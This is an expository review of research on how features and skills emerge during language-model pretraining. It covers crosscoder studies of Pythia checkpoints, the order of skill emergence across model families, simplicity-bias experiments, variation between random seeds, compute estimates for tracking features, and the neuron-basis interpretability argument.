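The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with each feature's contribution, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty uses each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its direction, so making the strengths smaller and the directions longer to compensate doesn't reduce it.

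Here is an example with two checkpoints, two features and activations of two numbers:

| Feature | Direction at A | Length at A | Direction at B | Length at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Captain" | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| A repeated phrase | (0, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 |

If the features have strengths 1 and 2 on some token, the crosscoder rebuilds the activation as (2, 0) at checkpoint A and as (0, 1) + (3, 4) = (3, 5) at checkpoint B. Between the two checkpoints, the "Captain" feature's vector has halved in length and turned by 90 degrees, but the feature has kept its place in the list. The repeated-phrase feature's vector has grown from zero length, which shows that the feature has appeared.

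The repeated-phrase feature's direction has zero length at checkpoint A because any other length would increase both the squared error and the penalty. For example, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would add (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction of an activation that doesn't contain the feature, raising the squared error by 4. Training therefore shortens the direction to zero.

Ge and colleagues tested whether a feature's length reliably indicates its presence. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to predict from the activation alone whether a crosscoder feature was active. Across checkpoints, the probe's error and the feature's length had an average correlation of −0.867, so features were generally easier to detect when they were longer. The correlation doesn't show whether the model used those features.

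Sharing one list of strengths works best when a feature is active on mostly the same tokens throughout training. If the tokens change, the crosscoder may split what a person would call one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that responded to long repeated passages. Each appeared and disappeared suddenly, and each covered a different stretch of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, even though nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had just one of them. Such splits were rare and mostly affected features that were active very often, but because of them, a feature that seems to appear suddenly may be a small change in an older one.

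### Old features fade and new ones appear

In their main experiments, Ge and colleagues studied 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, 20 of them from before step 10,000. They examined layer 6 of the 160-million-weight model with up to 98,304 features, and layer 16 of the 6.9-billion-weight model with 32,768. At each checkpoint of the smaller model, the crosscoder rebuilt activations about as well as a separate sparse autoencoder did.

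Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed at step 0, as we would expect, since random models also have readable features. These shrank and recovered abruptly around step 128, then gradually faded. The others had little length until about step 1,000, then grew, some suddenly and some slowly.

Most of the new features lasted, staying above a minimum length at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that emerged in that period had to stay above the minimum at nearly all 21 to pass 60%.

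These features also changed direction sharply near step 1,000. Their directions before and after were almost at right angles, as we would expect of two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. After that they turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from soon after step 1,000. Part of the sharp turn may mean little, because the direction of a feature with almost no length is poorly defined.

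Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more copies of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, in a version of GPT-2, and with a different collection of text. When they used only 16 of the checkpoints, the curves were nearly the same but less detailed.

They also trained a separate crosscoder for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Most middle layers behaved like layer 6, but most features in the first two layers existed from step 0. These features tend to respond to single tokens, as features in models with random weights do, so their presence at step 0 doesn't mean that those layers learned early.

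### Word frequencies come first

The loss falls quickly in the first thousand steps, although few new features appear. Ge and colleagues explain this by comparing the model's predictions with how common each token is and how often each token follows another. The predictions quickly came close to both, and the loss during this period approached the lowest value that a model could reach using these frequencies alone.

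They therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase, in which the model fits these frequencies, and a feature learning phase, in which it builds new sparse features. The division makes sense for a middle layer, because the model can fit the frequencies without creating new features there. To predict what usually follows "New", for example, it only needs to identify the current token, and a random embedding already does that.

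A measure of crowding changed at about the same time. For a feature with direction dᵢ, its dimensionality is

‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two equal features in the same direction score ½ each. In the pentagon from the earlier toy network, the sum for each feature is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each scores 0.4. The five scores add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions available.

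In both Pythia models, this total first fell, then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that training squeezes the initial features together to make room for new ones. But a crosscoder detects only structure that it can describe as a sparse set of features, so the model might still build other kinds of structure earlier.

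### Do complex features come later?

Ge and colleagues tested whether simpler features develop before more complex ones. They picked 100 new features at random and gave Claude Sonnet 4 the passages where each was most active. Claude rated each feature's complexity from 1, for a single word or token, to 5, for varied contexts with a common theme. Features with higher ratings tended to reach their greatest length later, with a correlation of 0.309.

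That correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.095, so the timing of the peak accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings. With only 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.48. The sample excluded features that existed at step 0, and including them might have strengthened the correlation, since many are both early and simple.

The ratings also measure how complicated a feature looks from its examples, which may differ from how much computation it requires. For example, a previous-token feature can be active on almost any word, so its examples look varied, but a single attention head can compute it.

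Previous-token, induction and context-sensitive features give clearer evidence. Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to find them in the larger model. An induction feature, for instance, had to be active when a pair of tokens was repeated but not when the pair first occurred. Previous-token features appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction and context-sensitive features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

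The dates for induction features are surprisingly late, since the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models formed after the equivalent of only about 1,200 to 2,400 Pythia steps. The late features may be more specialised versions of earlier ones, like the three features for repeated passages in the smaller model. If so, their dates show when the model refined an ability it already had.

These results also don't show that the induction features were built from the previous-token features, since both came from the same layer. The crosscoders for the smaller model's 12 layers don't show this either, because Ge and colleagues trained each one separately and did not trace connections between their features.

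### When a feature starts to matter

To find out which features affect behaviour, Ge and colleagues used tasks such as choosing the verb in "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then deleted either the features with the largest estimated effects or all the others. A few dozen features were usually enough to destroy or restore performance across the checkpoints, while deleting random features had much less effect.

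In the example about teachers, features for plural nouns appeared first. Later features marked phrases such as "near the desk" or the ends of those phrases. The most important feature kept switching among three of these later ones, so the model kept changing how it did the task.

One exception was a task in which the model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to restore it.

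Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this kind of effect as their main measure. They studied models with about a billion weights from three families: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They first looked for checkpoints where grammar scores or middle-layer activations changed sharply, then trained crosscoders on two or three of these at a time. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and the end of training).

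The researchers defined a feature's indirect effect as the increase in m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb) when they set the feature to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, so m is −1.10. If setting the feature to zero changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, m becomes −0.22 and the effect is 0.88. In practice, they estimated the effects from gradients.

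The relative indirect effect divides the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total. If the three effects are 0.22, 0.88 and 1.10, the shares are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. These are four of the features they found in Pythia:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
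| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Among the most important features, detectors for particular tokens generally gave way to detectors for grammatical classes. This continued after 4 billion tokens, although the model's accuracy on the task had levelled off. OLMo showed a similar change over a longer period. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared between languages, especially languages written in the Latin script. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation.

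The shares don't show how large a feature's effect is, or whether the feature helps or hurts. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the first problem by choosing features with large effects. Three checkpoints are also too few to date a change precisely. Because the researchers chose checkpoints where scores or activations changed sharply, the method could miss changes at other points in training.

They also tested the two measures by deleting important features one at a time. In one comparison between steps 64 and 512, the relative effect had a rank correlation of 0.934 with the deletion results, compared with 0.316 for relative length. The correlation for relative length was much higher in most other comparisons, often above 0.75. The relative effect had an advantage because it estimates what deletion does. Even so, a feature's length at the earliest checkpoints may be a poor guide to whether the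 model uses it.

### What happens near step 1,000?

Ge and colleagues can place the turning point only within a span of about 3 billion tokens, because the only Pythia checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000 is at step 1,000. Their test with 16 checkpoints can't narrow this span because it uses even fewer checkpoints.

Pythia's learning rate also peaks in this stretch. It rises steadily for the first 1,430 steps, called warm-up, and then slowly falls. The features might start to grow around this time because of this schedule, rather than because the model has finished learning word frequencies.

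He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give some evidence on this from the readout, the table of weights that turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. Each token has one row, and its score is the dot product of that row with the activation. They trained crosscoders on these rows from the same 32 Pythia checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used. They didn't need any text because the rows are weights, which can be read directly from each checkpoint.

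They combined six measures of change, such as changes in the lengths and directions of features. In all three Pythia models they tested, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Of 21 crosscoders with different settings, 20 gave this window and the other gave the next one. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, probes could also use the rows to identify 35 categories of word, such as animals. For 33 of them, the largest improvement came between steps 128 and 1,000.

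To find out what sets this timing, He and colleagues trained four small models with 31 million weights. They changed either the length of the warm-up or the learning rate of the readout alone:

| Readout's learning rate | Warm-up | Step at which feature lengths changed most |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 1,430 steps | 2,048 |
| Normal | 1,430 steps | 1,024 |
| Normal | 715 steps | 1,024 |
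| Four times normal | 1,430 steps | 512 |

Halving the warm-up didn't change the date, which suggests that the end of warm-up doesn't determine it. But the checkpoints were again far apart, so the test could have missed a smaller shift. Each row comes from only one training run, and features in the middle layers might respond differently.

Changing the readout's learning rate shifted when the change in the readout occurred, although the four models finished with nearly the same loss. So the timing of such a change can depend on a training setting that has little effect on the model's final performance.

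The choice of checkpoints can also affect what a crosscoder finds. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B's readout, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. When He and colleagues trained another crosscoder only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards, 0.02% of features followed this pattern. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that persisted through training ranged from under 1% to 83%, depending on the crosscoder's settings. The date of the main change varied much less than these shares. The two histories that Ge and colleagues describe may also depend on the choice of checkpoints, since their 16-checkpoint test still included the start of training.

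### Information that the outputs don't show yet

The readout has to learn to use what the layers below it encode. Suppose the last activation is (1, 2), and the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is" is (0.5, −0.5). The difference in scores is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model scores "is" higher. If training changes the difference between the rows to (0, 1), the difference in scores becomes 2 and the model scores "are" higher, although the activation hasn't changed.

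He and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a simple probe on the last activation could tell whether the subject was singular or plural 93% of the time, up from 60% at step 0. The probe was tested on nouns absent from its training data, and a probe that used only the words in the prompt stayed near chance. The model still chose the correct verb only half the time, and replacing its readout with one from any other intermediate checkpoint didn't help.

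By step 1,000, the model's own choices had improved too. The delay therefore lasted about one checkpoint interval, and its exact length is unknown. In harder sentences, such as "The author that admires the senators likes", part of the gap remained at the end of training.

At step 512, the model's predictions may depend almost entirely on word frequencies, but its last layer already has information about grammar. The idea of a statistical learning phase therefore seems to describe the model's outputs better than its activations. Accuracy scores, such as those Bayazit and colleagues used to choose checkpoints, can also make grammar appear to be learned later than it was.

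The evidence that early readouts lag behind in general is weaker. Replacing the readout of Pythia-1B at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 on Wikipedia text in nine languages. But only 2.3% of the predictions were for English, and on English text the same replacement raised the loss by 0.73. Pythia trained mostly on English, so the average may be a poor guide to the replacement's effect on the kind of text the model was mainly trained on.

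### Looking back from the last checkpoint

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used one ordinary sparse autoencoder instead of a crosscoder. They trained it on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, then applied it to 24 earlier ones. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions. The autoencoder had 512 features, with only one active at a time, and a language model labelled them with topics such as "Newton's Laws Applications".

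Fewer than 3% of these features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share had risen 19 percentage points by step 5,000, and it rose another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell 32 points, before rising 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. By the end, over 99% of the features were active.

These dates probably don't show when the model acquired the knowledge, because an autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint detects features along their final directions. In the two-checkpoint example, an autoencoder trained on B would detect "Captain" along (0, 1). At A the feature's vector is (2, 0), so the autoencoder would miss it, even though the vector is twice as long as at B. When He and colleagues applied an autoencoder from the final checkpoint to Pythia-160M's readout, it also fitted the early checkpoints badly.

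The rise to over 99% could therefore partly reflect features turning towards their final directions. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the temporary fall happened because the model was reorganising its features or because training had become less effective for a while, but they did not test either explanation.

The researchers also report that features for physics, mathematics and law were active from the first steps, while those for history and biology were inactive until about step 10,000. But the model was still nearly random at the first steps, so the early activity isn't evidence that it knew those subjects. The subject groups are also doubtful, because the researchers formed them by comparing the wording of the features' labels. The history group had only three features, labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions".

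### Where the four studies agree on timing

All four studies found a large change in Pythia within the first 5,000 of its 143,000 steps:

| Study | What changed | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | most new middle-layer features began to grow | around 1,000 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% | 64 to 2,000 |
| He and colleagues | the readout changed most | 512 to 1,600 |
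| Sawmya and colleagues | activity of the final features first rose sharply | 1,000 to 5,000 |

The timings are compatible with one broad change between about steps 500 and 2,000, although the studies measured different things. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the models share the same learning-rate warm-up, order of training data and set of checkpoints.

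Results from other model families are less consistent. The GPT-2 model that Ge and colleagues examined also changed near step 1,000. In OLMo-1B, Bayazit and colleagues saw the first jump in accuracy at about 2 billion tokens, which is similar to the amount for Pythia but less than a thousandth of OLMo's full training. In the newer OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found the largest readout change 1–3% of the way through the main stage of training, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

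The studies also agree that features keep changing after this early period. Ge and colleagues found new induction and context-sensitive features appearing long after step 10,000, and Bayazit and colleagues found that different features became important while accuracy stayed level. The studies agree much less on when the largest later changes happen. The jump that Sawmya and colleagues report between steps 30,000 and 40,000 has no clear counterpart in the other three studies.

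## The order in which skills appear across different models

The early change that several studies found in Pythia could be a general stage of learning or a result of Pythia's data and settings. Comparing features between model families is difficult because even two dictionaries trained on the same model often contain different features. Skills are easier to compare because researchers can give every model the same questions.

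In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models acquire skills in a common order. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis predicts that simple skills appear no later than the skills that combine them, that different models follow a similar order, and that tasks with similar internal representations have similar learning curves.

### Ninety-one small tasks

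The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, capitalising a letter, forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks are composite, and most of these chain simple tasks together. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

Liu and colleagues compared ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights: four Pythia models, three from OLMo-2, one from OLMo-3, and two from the LLM360 project. The LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, had very different training data, with far more code in Crystal's. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all saved within the first trillion tokens of training.

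A task's emergence point is the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold (80% in the main comparison). Tasks that a model never learned tied for last in its ranking.

Copying and answering simple questions about pronouns came early in all the models. Changing letters between upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally harder tasks and many of the composite tasks. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. It ranged from 0.64, for the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, to 0.93.

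The agreement depends on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues used relative thresholds, such as half of a model's own best accuracy on the task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They point out that a weak model can pass a relative threshold while still performing poorly, since a model whose best accuracy is 20% only has to reach 10%.

Ties for last place may be another reason for the difference. Suppose two models learn the same five tasks out of ten, but in unrelated orders. The other five tasks tie for last in both rankings, so the rank correlation is still about 0.86. With a relative threshold, any task on which a model ever scores above zero gets an emergence point, so there are fewer ties. Part of the 0.81 may therefore reflect agreement about which tasks the models learn at all. Repeating the comparison with only the tasks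 both models learned would show how large that part is.

### A composite task and its components

One composite task asks for the -ing form of a verb in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Its components are forming "running" and capitalising. If a model carries out the two steps independently, its accuracy on the composite is the product of its accuracies on the components. Here is an example with invented numbers:

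| Checkpoint | Capitalising | -ing form | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 60% | 51% |
| B | 92% | 82% | 75% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Capitalising passes 80% at checkpoint A, the -ing form at B and the composite at C. The composite comes last even though the model had nothing new to learn about combining the steps. The 80% threshold makes three gradual improvements look like three separate events.

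In the real models, Liu and colleagues found that composite skills emerged no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. The composite emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. They counted a composite as in order if it first passed the threshold at the same checkpoint as its components. This rule is generous when checkpoints are many billions of tokens apart.

The three strongest exceptions all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of this task uses whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the simple version may have been harder than the composites.

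### Predicting a learning curve from a representation

Liu and colleagues usually represented a task by averaging one layer's activations at the end of many prompts, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of the other tasks, weighting tasks with similar representations more heavily.

The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The predicted curve for the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model was almost exactly right for translating a French word into English capitals, with an R² of 0.99, but R² was only 0.51 for the same task from English to French.

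R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures how well the predicted curve matches the shape of the true one, and a prediction that was always half the true accuracy would still score 1. The average error in accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points, and it grew by an average of 13.5 points when the predictions used only simple tasks. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that composites share some difficulty that their components lack, although multiplying accuracies, as in the table above, would also leave a gap.

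The method can't forecast a skill that a model doesn't have yet, because the representation comes from correct answers. Many composite tasks also closely resemble other tasks, differing, for example, in translating Spanish instead of French. Most learning curves rise, so comparing the predictions with a plain average of the other curves would show how much the representations add.

### Why the order doesn't locate the layers

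A consistent order, with component skills learned before the composites that use them, is evidence that some skills depend on others. But it doesn't show where the network computes them. To produce "RUNNING", a network could form "running" in one layer and capitalise it in a later one, or it could produce the capitalised form directly. Both mechanisms could produce the same accuracy curve, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found both kinds in language models.

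The choice of layer for the representations doesn't settle this either. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because it distinguished the tasks well, and a layer can do that using results computed in earlier layers.

The way a model organises information and the layers that hold it can also settle at different times. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using questions about people mentioned in a text. After 5 billion tokens, the model seemed to represent a question by the name of the person it was about. It later switched to using the order in which the text mentioned people, but it could not yet use that order to find answers. The distribution of this information across layers settled last.

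### Simple statistics before complex ones

Different models may learn skills in the same order because the simplest patterns in their data are similar. Deep linear networks learn a dataset's strongest distinctions first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) looked for a similar order in image classifiers.

They trained a network called ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained copies with the same starting weights on three artificial versions of the dataset, called clones, and tested every network on real photographs. The table shows how long each copy's accuracy matched that of the network trained on real ones:

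| Clone | What it preserves from each category | Steps matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together | about 50 |
| Images from a simple generator | also some patterns that involve more pixels | about 1,000 |
| Images from a better generator | more of those patterns | about 2,000 |

During the first 50 steps, the extra detail in real photographs did not affect accuracy. The same order appeared in a transformer for images and in a network already trained on other photographs.

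A weakness of this design is that two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. For example, they edited a picture of an aeroplane so that its average colours and pixel correlations matched those of trucks. If a network classifies the edited picture as a truck, it must be relying on those simple statistics.

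Around training step 1,000, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the category they had been edited to match, compared with 10% for random guessing. This tendency weakened later in training. A second test used images that had a category's simple statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these images well early in training but less well later.

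For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. A model using only word frequency would predict "the" almost everywhere, while one using three-word sequences would predict "soup" after "bowl of". Belrose and colleagues generated text that preserved only the single-token frequencies of Pythia's training data, or only its pair frequencies. Pythia's loss reached its early low point on the single-token text before it did on the pair text. On both, the loss then rose until about step 1,000, as the models moved beyond these simple statistics.

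Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves. Making the learning-rate warm-up ten times longer did not consistently change their overall shape, which is further evidence that the warm-up alone doesn't cause Pythia's early stages.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues later extended this result in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024). They made clones of text that preserved interactions among only a limited number of tokens. Their transformers' error on simple interactions levelled off while the models were still learning complicated ones.

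*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints from transformers and two alternative architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In every architecture, the models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences, up to five words, the longest tested. Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases sooner than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later than the smaller one.

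Since the order persisted when the model's design changed, next-word prediction itself may cause much of it. But these tests measure only outputs, and Refinetti and colleagues left what happens in each layer to future work.

### Do repeated runs follow the same path?

Liu and colleagues used one training run of each model, so their results can't show how much the order varies by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies that kind of variation with nine more training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used different starting weights and a different order of the training text.

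Training followed broadly the same course across runs. Probes for seven linguistic properties began to improve around step 1,000 in all sizes and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with little variation between runs. Average scores on standard tests were also similar, except in two of the ten largest models, where the loss spiked. Statistics of these two models' weights looked unusual well before their scores fell. Even so, the researchers could not reliably predict final scores before step 120,000 of 143,000.

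The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models were still making the same uninformed choices, and then settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time.

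Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of these runs gave to the next token:

| Steps | Predictions of different runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | hardly change | almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16–256 | become much more alike | word frequencies |
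| 256–2,000 | move apart | how to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | slowly become more alike in larger models | in-context learning |

The runs diverge at roughly the time when most of Pythia's new middle-layer features begin to grow. The loss falls throughout, so all the models are improving, but in different ways. By the end, they agree well on frequent tokens and on grammatical words such as "the", but they agree less on rare tokens than they did before training.

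The timing of a single skill can vary widely too. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten training runs of each model size on a prompt that required continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. All the runs with 160 million or 410 million weights learned the skill, but at very different training steps, and some runs of smaller models never did.

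To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint must already have had much of what it needed in its other components. Unlike an accuracy curve, this kind of experiment shows which heads, and so which layers, matter. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they tested, which may exaggerate the result.

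They also trained small transformers on an artificial task with 16 similar parts, and different seeds learned the parts in different orders. A stable order may therefore require skills that differ clearly in difficulty or in how often the data require them. Liu and colleagues' tasks range from copying to multi-step arithmetic, so the overall order could be stable even if neighbouring skills often swap places.

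Some sudden jumps in accuracy result from how a task is scored. Suppose a model has to copy eight characters and gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will copy the whole string correctly only 43% of the time. If its accuracy on each character rises to 98%, its accuracy on the whole string rises to 85%, so a small improvement per character can move the whole-string score past an 80% threshold.

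In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At some model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric can't explain it. The average over runs like these can rise smoothly with model size even though few individual runs score close to it.

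Researchers can also change when skills appear. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million weights on formal logic, then replaced its embeddings and readout with random ones and trained it on ordinary text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, it reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. It finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model, although its perplexity was only 1% lower.

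## What following formation from the first step would require

None of the studies described so far follows features from the first training step, through every layer, to the finished model. Doing so would take frequent early checkpoints, measurements of all the layers together, units that researchers can recognise from one checkpoint to the next, and experiments that test what causes each change. Researchers have partly met each requirement, mostly in small models:

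| Requirement | A close attempt | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent early checkpoints | Lee and colleagues saved a 14-million-weight model every 100 steps | larger models |
| All layers together | Ge and colleagues trained a crosscoder for each of 12 layers | connections between layers |
| Recognisable units | crosscoder features | concepts that the crosscoder splits into several features |
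| Causal tests | Singh and colleagues clamped parts of a two-layer network throughout training | circuits that nobody has identified yet |

### Saving the early steps

Pythia is still unusual in having checkpoints from within the first 1,000 steps. Several newer open models also have public checkpoints, but they are further apart. OLMo-2-1B has one at step 0 and then one every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. LLM360's Amber has 360 checkpoints, about 3.5 billion tokens apart, and those for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 are about 94 billion tokens apart. In Pythia, most new middle-layer features began to grow after about 2 billion tokens, so a similar change in Amber or SmolLM3 could be over before the first checkpoint.

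Repeating the start of a training run takes little compute. Pythia-1B, for example, has about a billion weights. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the first 2,000 steps need about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish them in about 18 hours, compared with 1,250 hours for the whole run. Saving the weights at each of the first 2,000 steps takes 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

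Repeating the original run would fill the checkpoint gap near step 1,000. However, small numerical differences between machines can grow during training, so the repeat might not follow the original exactly. Restarting training from any saved step also requires the optimiser's running averages, and saving them would raise the storage to about 24 terabytes.

### What the crosscoders would cost

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, so its number of weights grows linearly with the number of checkpoints. Suppose each layer of Pythia-1B gets a dictionary of 65,536 features, 32 times the residual stream's width of 2,048. Each checkpoint adds about 268 million weights per layer (2 × 2,048 × 65,536).

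For the amount of training text, we can borrow a figure from Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which used 100 million tokens to train dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. With the same processor as before, all 16 layers would cost:

| Checkpoints | Storage for the model's weights | Crosscoder weights | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, as in Ge and colleagues' study | 64 GB | 137 billion | 57 hours |
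| 154, all of Pythia's | 308 GB | 661 billion | 280 hours |
| 2,000, one for each early step | 4 TB | 8.6 trillion | 3,600 hours |

Using all of Pythia's public checkpoints would take about 22% as much computation as training the model, and using every early step would take nearly three times as much as training. These estimates are low because large dictionaries may need more text and researchers usually try several settings.

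Memory is a bigger obstacle than processor time. With 2,000 checkpoints, the crosscoder for a single layer would have 537 billion weights, over 500 times as many as the model has. Researchers could train smaller crosscoders on overlapping groups of checkpoints, but they would have to match features between groups. Storing the activations is also impractical, because they would fill about 210 terabytes for just 32 checkpoints. It would be better to recompute them when needed.

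Even then, 16 separate crosscoders would not show which lower features produce which higher ones. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small are dictionaries designed to show this. Each feature takes its input from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, this design needs about 3.4 billion weights to describe a model that has 124 million, and that covers only the finished model, without any earlier checkpoints.

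### Following neurons instead

Tracking neurons would avoid much of this computation. Within a training run, neuron 200 in layer 5 is the same neuron at every checkpoint, so researchers can follow it by its number without training or matching any dictionaries. Running 100 million tokens through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and recording what activates its 131,072 MLP neurons would take about 21 processor hours.

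Most researchers gave up on neurons because so many respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. Neurons in many recent language models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata examines each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

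In the essay, Cammarata also argues that a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then branches out from it to others. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". At the end of training, the first and last patterns look unrelated, but the checkpoints show how one led to the other. If this is common, some neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures can be understood only from their training history.

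Other recent work supports parts of this case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

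Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to a given neuron. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. The simulated activity undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

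A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that makes the token "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

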